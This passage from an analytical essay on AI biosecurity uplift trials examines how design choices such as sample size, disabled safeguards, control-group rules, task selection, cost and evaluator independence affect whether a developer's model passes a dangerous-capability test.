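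Another team tests the same model on the same task but chooses a thorough design, with 100 people per group. It trains everyone, gives them ten days, switches the safeguards off and allows the control group only the internet. It points out that an attacker can practise, take time and look for ways around the filters. Success rates are 10% without AI and 30% with it, so the trial has a 98% chance of finding significant uplift and the developer will almost certainly fail.

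Real trials have diverged as widely, as Active Site's and Zhang's did, though with different tasks.

The next table starts with the quick design and cumulatively adds rules from the specification, one at a time. The chances come from the same approximation as before, which is rough when few people succeed.

| Design | Control group | AI group | Ratio | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick design | 6.5% | 8% | 1.2 | 91% |
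| Train everyone | 8% | 11% | 1.4 | 86% |
| Allow no AI in the control group | 5% | 11% | 2.2 | 66% |
| Switch the safeguards off | 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 42% |
| Allow ten days | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 12% |
| Recruit 232 people per group | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | Below 0.1% |

Any one rule in the table, applied alone to the quick design, would still leave the developer with at least an 83% chance of passing. Training everyone or giving them extra time does little while the safeguards are on and the control group has an AI of its own. This fits a warning in *Principles and Guidelines* that its guidelines depend on one another, so researchers can't simply adopt a lighter version.

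The decision rule has a large effect on its own. If the developer must rule out a doubling of the success rate, the quick design with 60 people per group passes only about 18% of the time, and most of the other results are inconclusive. But with 1,000 people per group, it passes about nine times in ten, as often as it did under the lenient rule. These passes are statistically correct, because beginners really do succeed only 1.2 times as often with the restricted model as with last year's model. Without rules on safeguards, training and the control group, a strict decision rule would therefore let the developer pass by precisely measuring the wrong effect.

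A developer could follow every rule in this second table and still pick a task on which its model gives no help. If 10% of people succeeded in both groups, a trial with 232 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. A positive control might not reveal the problem, since a written guide could raise success on that task even though the AI doesn't. The best protection is to have an outside body choose the tasks.

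### Cost and the shortage of testers

The full version of this trial would need 619 people: 232 in the control group, 232 with the new model and 155 in the positive control. At Active Site's cost of about $12,400 per participant, it would cost $7.7 million. The true cost might be lower because this trial would last ten days rather than Active Site's eight weeks, but few small developers could pay anything close to $7.7 million.

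A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution doesn't need the trial. The expense then falls mainly on developers that want to use a trial to justify omitting safeguards, which seems fair. The objection to the expense is stronger for developers of downloadable models, which can't avoid the trial this way.

Testing several models in one trial would require fewer participants. Five separate trials would take 3,095 people, but five models sharing one control group and one positive control would need only 1,547. However, an unusually able control group would distort all five verdicts in the same direction, and companies would have to agree on a schedule. Paskov and colleagues think public and philanthropic funders are well placed to pay for such studies, which no single organisation has much reason to run.

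More funding can't quickly increase the number of qualified people. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues needed at least four expert ratings for each of about 700 plans, or some 2,800 ratings from 67 experts. They suggest that an AI could give preliminary scores for experts to check. This might work, but someone would first have to show that the AI isn't biased in favour of text written by another AI. In a binding trial, the scoring model also shouldn't come from the developer under test.

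The people who design these trials are scarce too. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, and later interviewees often named people already on the list. Shen Zhou Hong is first author on the Active Site trial and co-wrote the interview study. Luca Righetti is a senior author on the trial and co-wrote the STREAM reporting standard. This overlap is normal in a young field and doesn't suggest bias, but a regulator might struggle to find a reviewer with no connection to a trial.

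### Tasks that age and tests that lose realism

A fixed task gets easier to prepare for with each use, and a fixed time limit can become unsuitable as models improve. Paskov and colleagues recommend that policymakers rely on several studies with different designs instead of one definitive trial, because tighter control often makes a study less realistic.

A pass-or-fail trial could also omit the detailed record of people's mistakes that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends. That record could help identify new safeguards, such as having a model refuse to give instructions for particular equipment. A team can still keep transcripts and interview participants while basing the verdict on one outcome, but this adds to the cost.

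Most of these objections are weaker if a standard fixes only some values and sets a procedure for updating the rest. The group without AI, the switched-off safeguards, the three possible verdicts and the 5% error allowance should rarely change. Gupta and colleagues similarly expect to recalibrate their own framework's thresholds, scoring and scenarios as models improve, but think its overall structure will last.

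| Value | When to update it |
|---|---|
| Task pool | After each use, or when a task leaks |
| Pass mark | When fewer than 10% or more than 40% of the control group succeed in two trials in a row |
| Time limit | When many people are still succeeding on the last day |
| AI skills test | Every year |
| Blocked AI tools | Before each trial |
| Uplift limit | Only after a public consultation |

The update procedure would also need rules, or sponsors would try to influence the updates instead. Changes should apply only to trials registered afterwards, so that nobody can adjust a value for a trial already under way. The outside body should also test old and new tasks side by side with the same positive control. Otherwise, a fall in measured uplift might mean only that the new tasks are harder.

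Revising standards can be slow. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, a set of rules on open research that many journals use, appeared in 2015 and had a major revision in 2025, with an advisory board and public comment. A ten-year cycle would be too slow for models that developers replace within months. A small panel that can change tasks and time limits every few months would be fast enough, but easier to lobby. The uplift limit belongs in the slower process because it determines how much added danger the public has to accept.

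### A detailed standard or an evaluator's judgement

A regulator could skip most of this detail and ask a competent outside evaluator whether the trial was good enough. The evaluator can notice problems that no rule anticipated, such as a task that meets every requirement but has little to do with a real attack, and can adapt immediately to new kinds of models. This may be much fairer than a checklist for a developer with an unusual model.

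But relying on judgement restores some of the freedom that a standard removes. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research in which other researchers reanalysed published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the original team's qualitative conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, but closely matched its estimate in only 34%. If the limit is a doubling, one honest evaluator might estimate a ratio of 1.8 and another 2.2 from the same data. A developer allowed to choose its evaluator can look for one whose usual methods give lower estimates.

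An evaluator that depends on developers for fees will want to be hired again, and one that depends on them for access to unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator known for discovering dangers may instead favor alarming results, which bring attention and grants. There is little direct evidence of how strong these pressures are in uplift trials. Disclosing support from AI companies, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, helps readers but doesn't change who funds the evaluator.

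A regulator could weaken these incentives by assigning evaluators from an approved list, paying them a flat fee from a fund to which all developers contribute, and publishing their findings regardless of the result. Because evaluators are scarce, the list would be short, and the same few would assess each developer repeatedly.

The two approaches can also be combined. The standard could set minimum requirements, which the evaluator could add to but never waive. For example, the evaluator could declare a compliant trial inconclusive because the task was unrealistic, but it couldn't pass a trial that was too small. This would prevent evaluators from winning business by offering leniency on the minimum requirements. An evaluator could still be too cautious, so a developer should get written reasons and be able to appeal to a different evaluator.

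This arrangement is hardest to apply to thresholds about rare experts, such as Anthropic's CB-2. No trial can satisfy the sample-size rule for these thresholds, so the verdict has to depend mostly on the evaluator's judgement. A small trial that found large uplift could still count as a warning, but a null result from one shouldn't count in the developer's favour.
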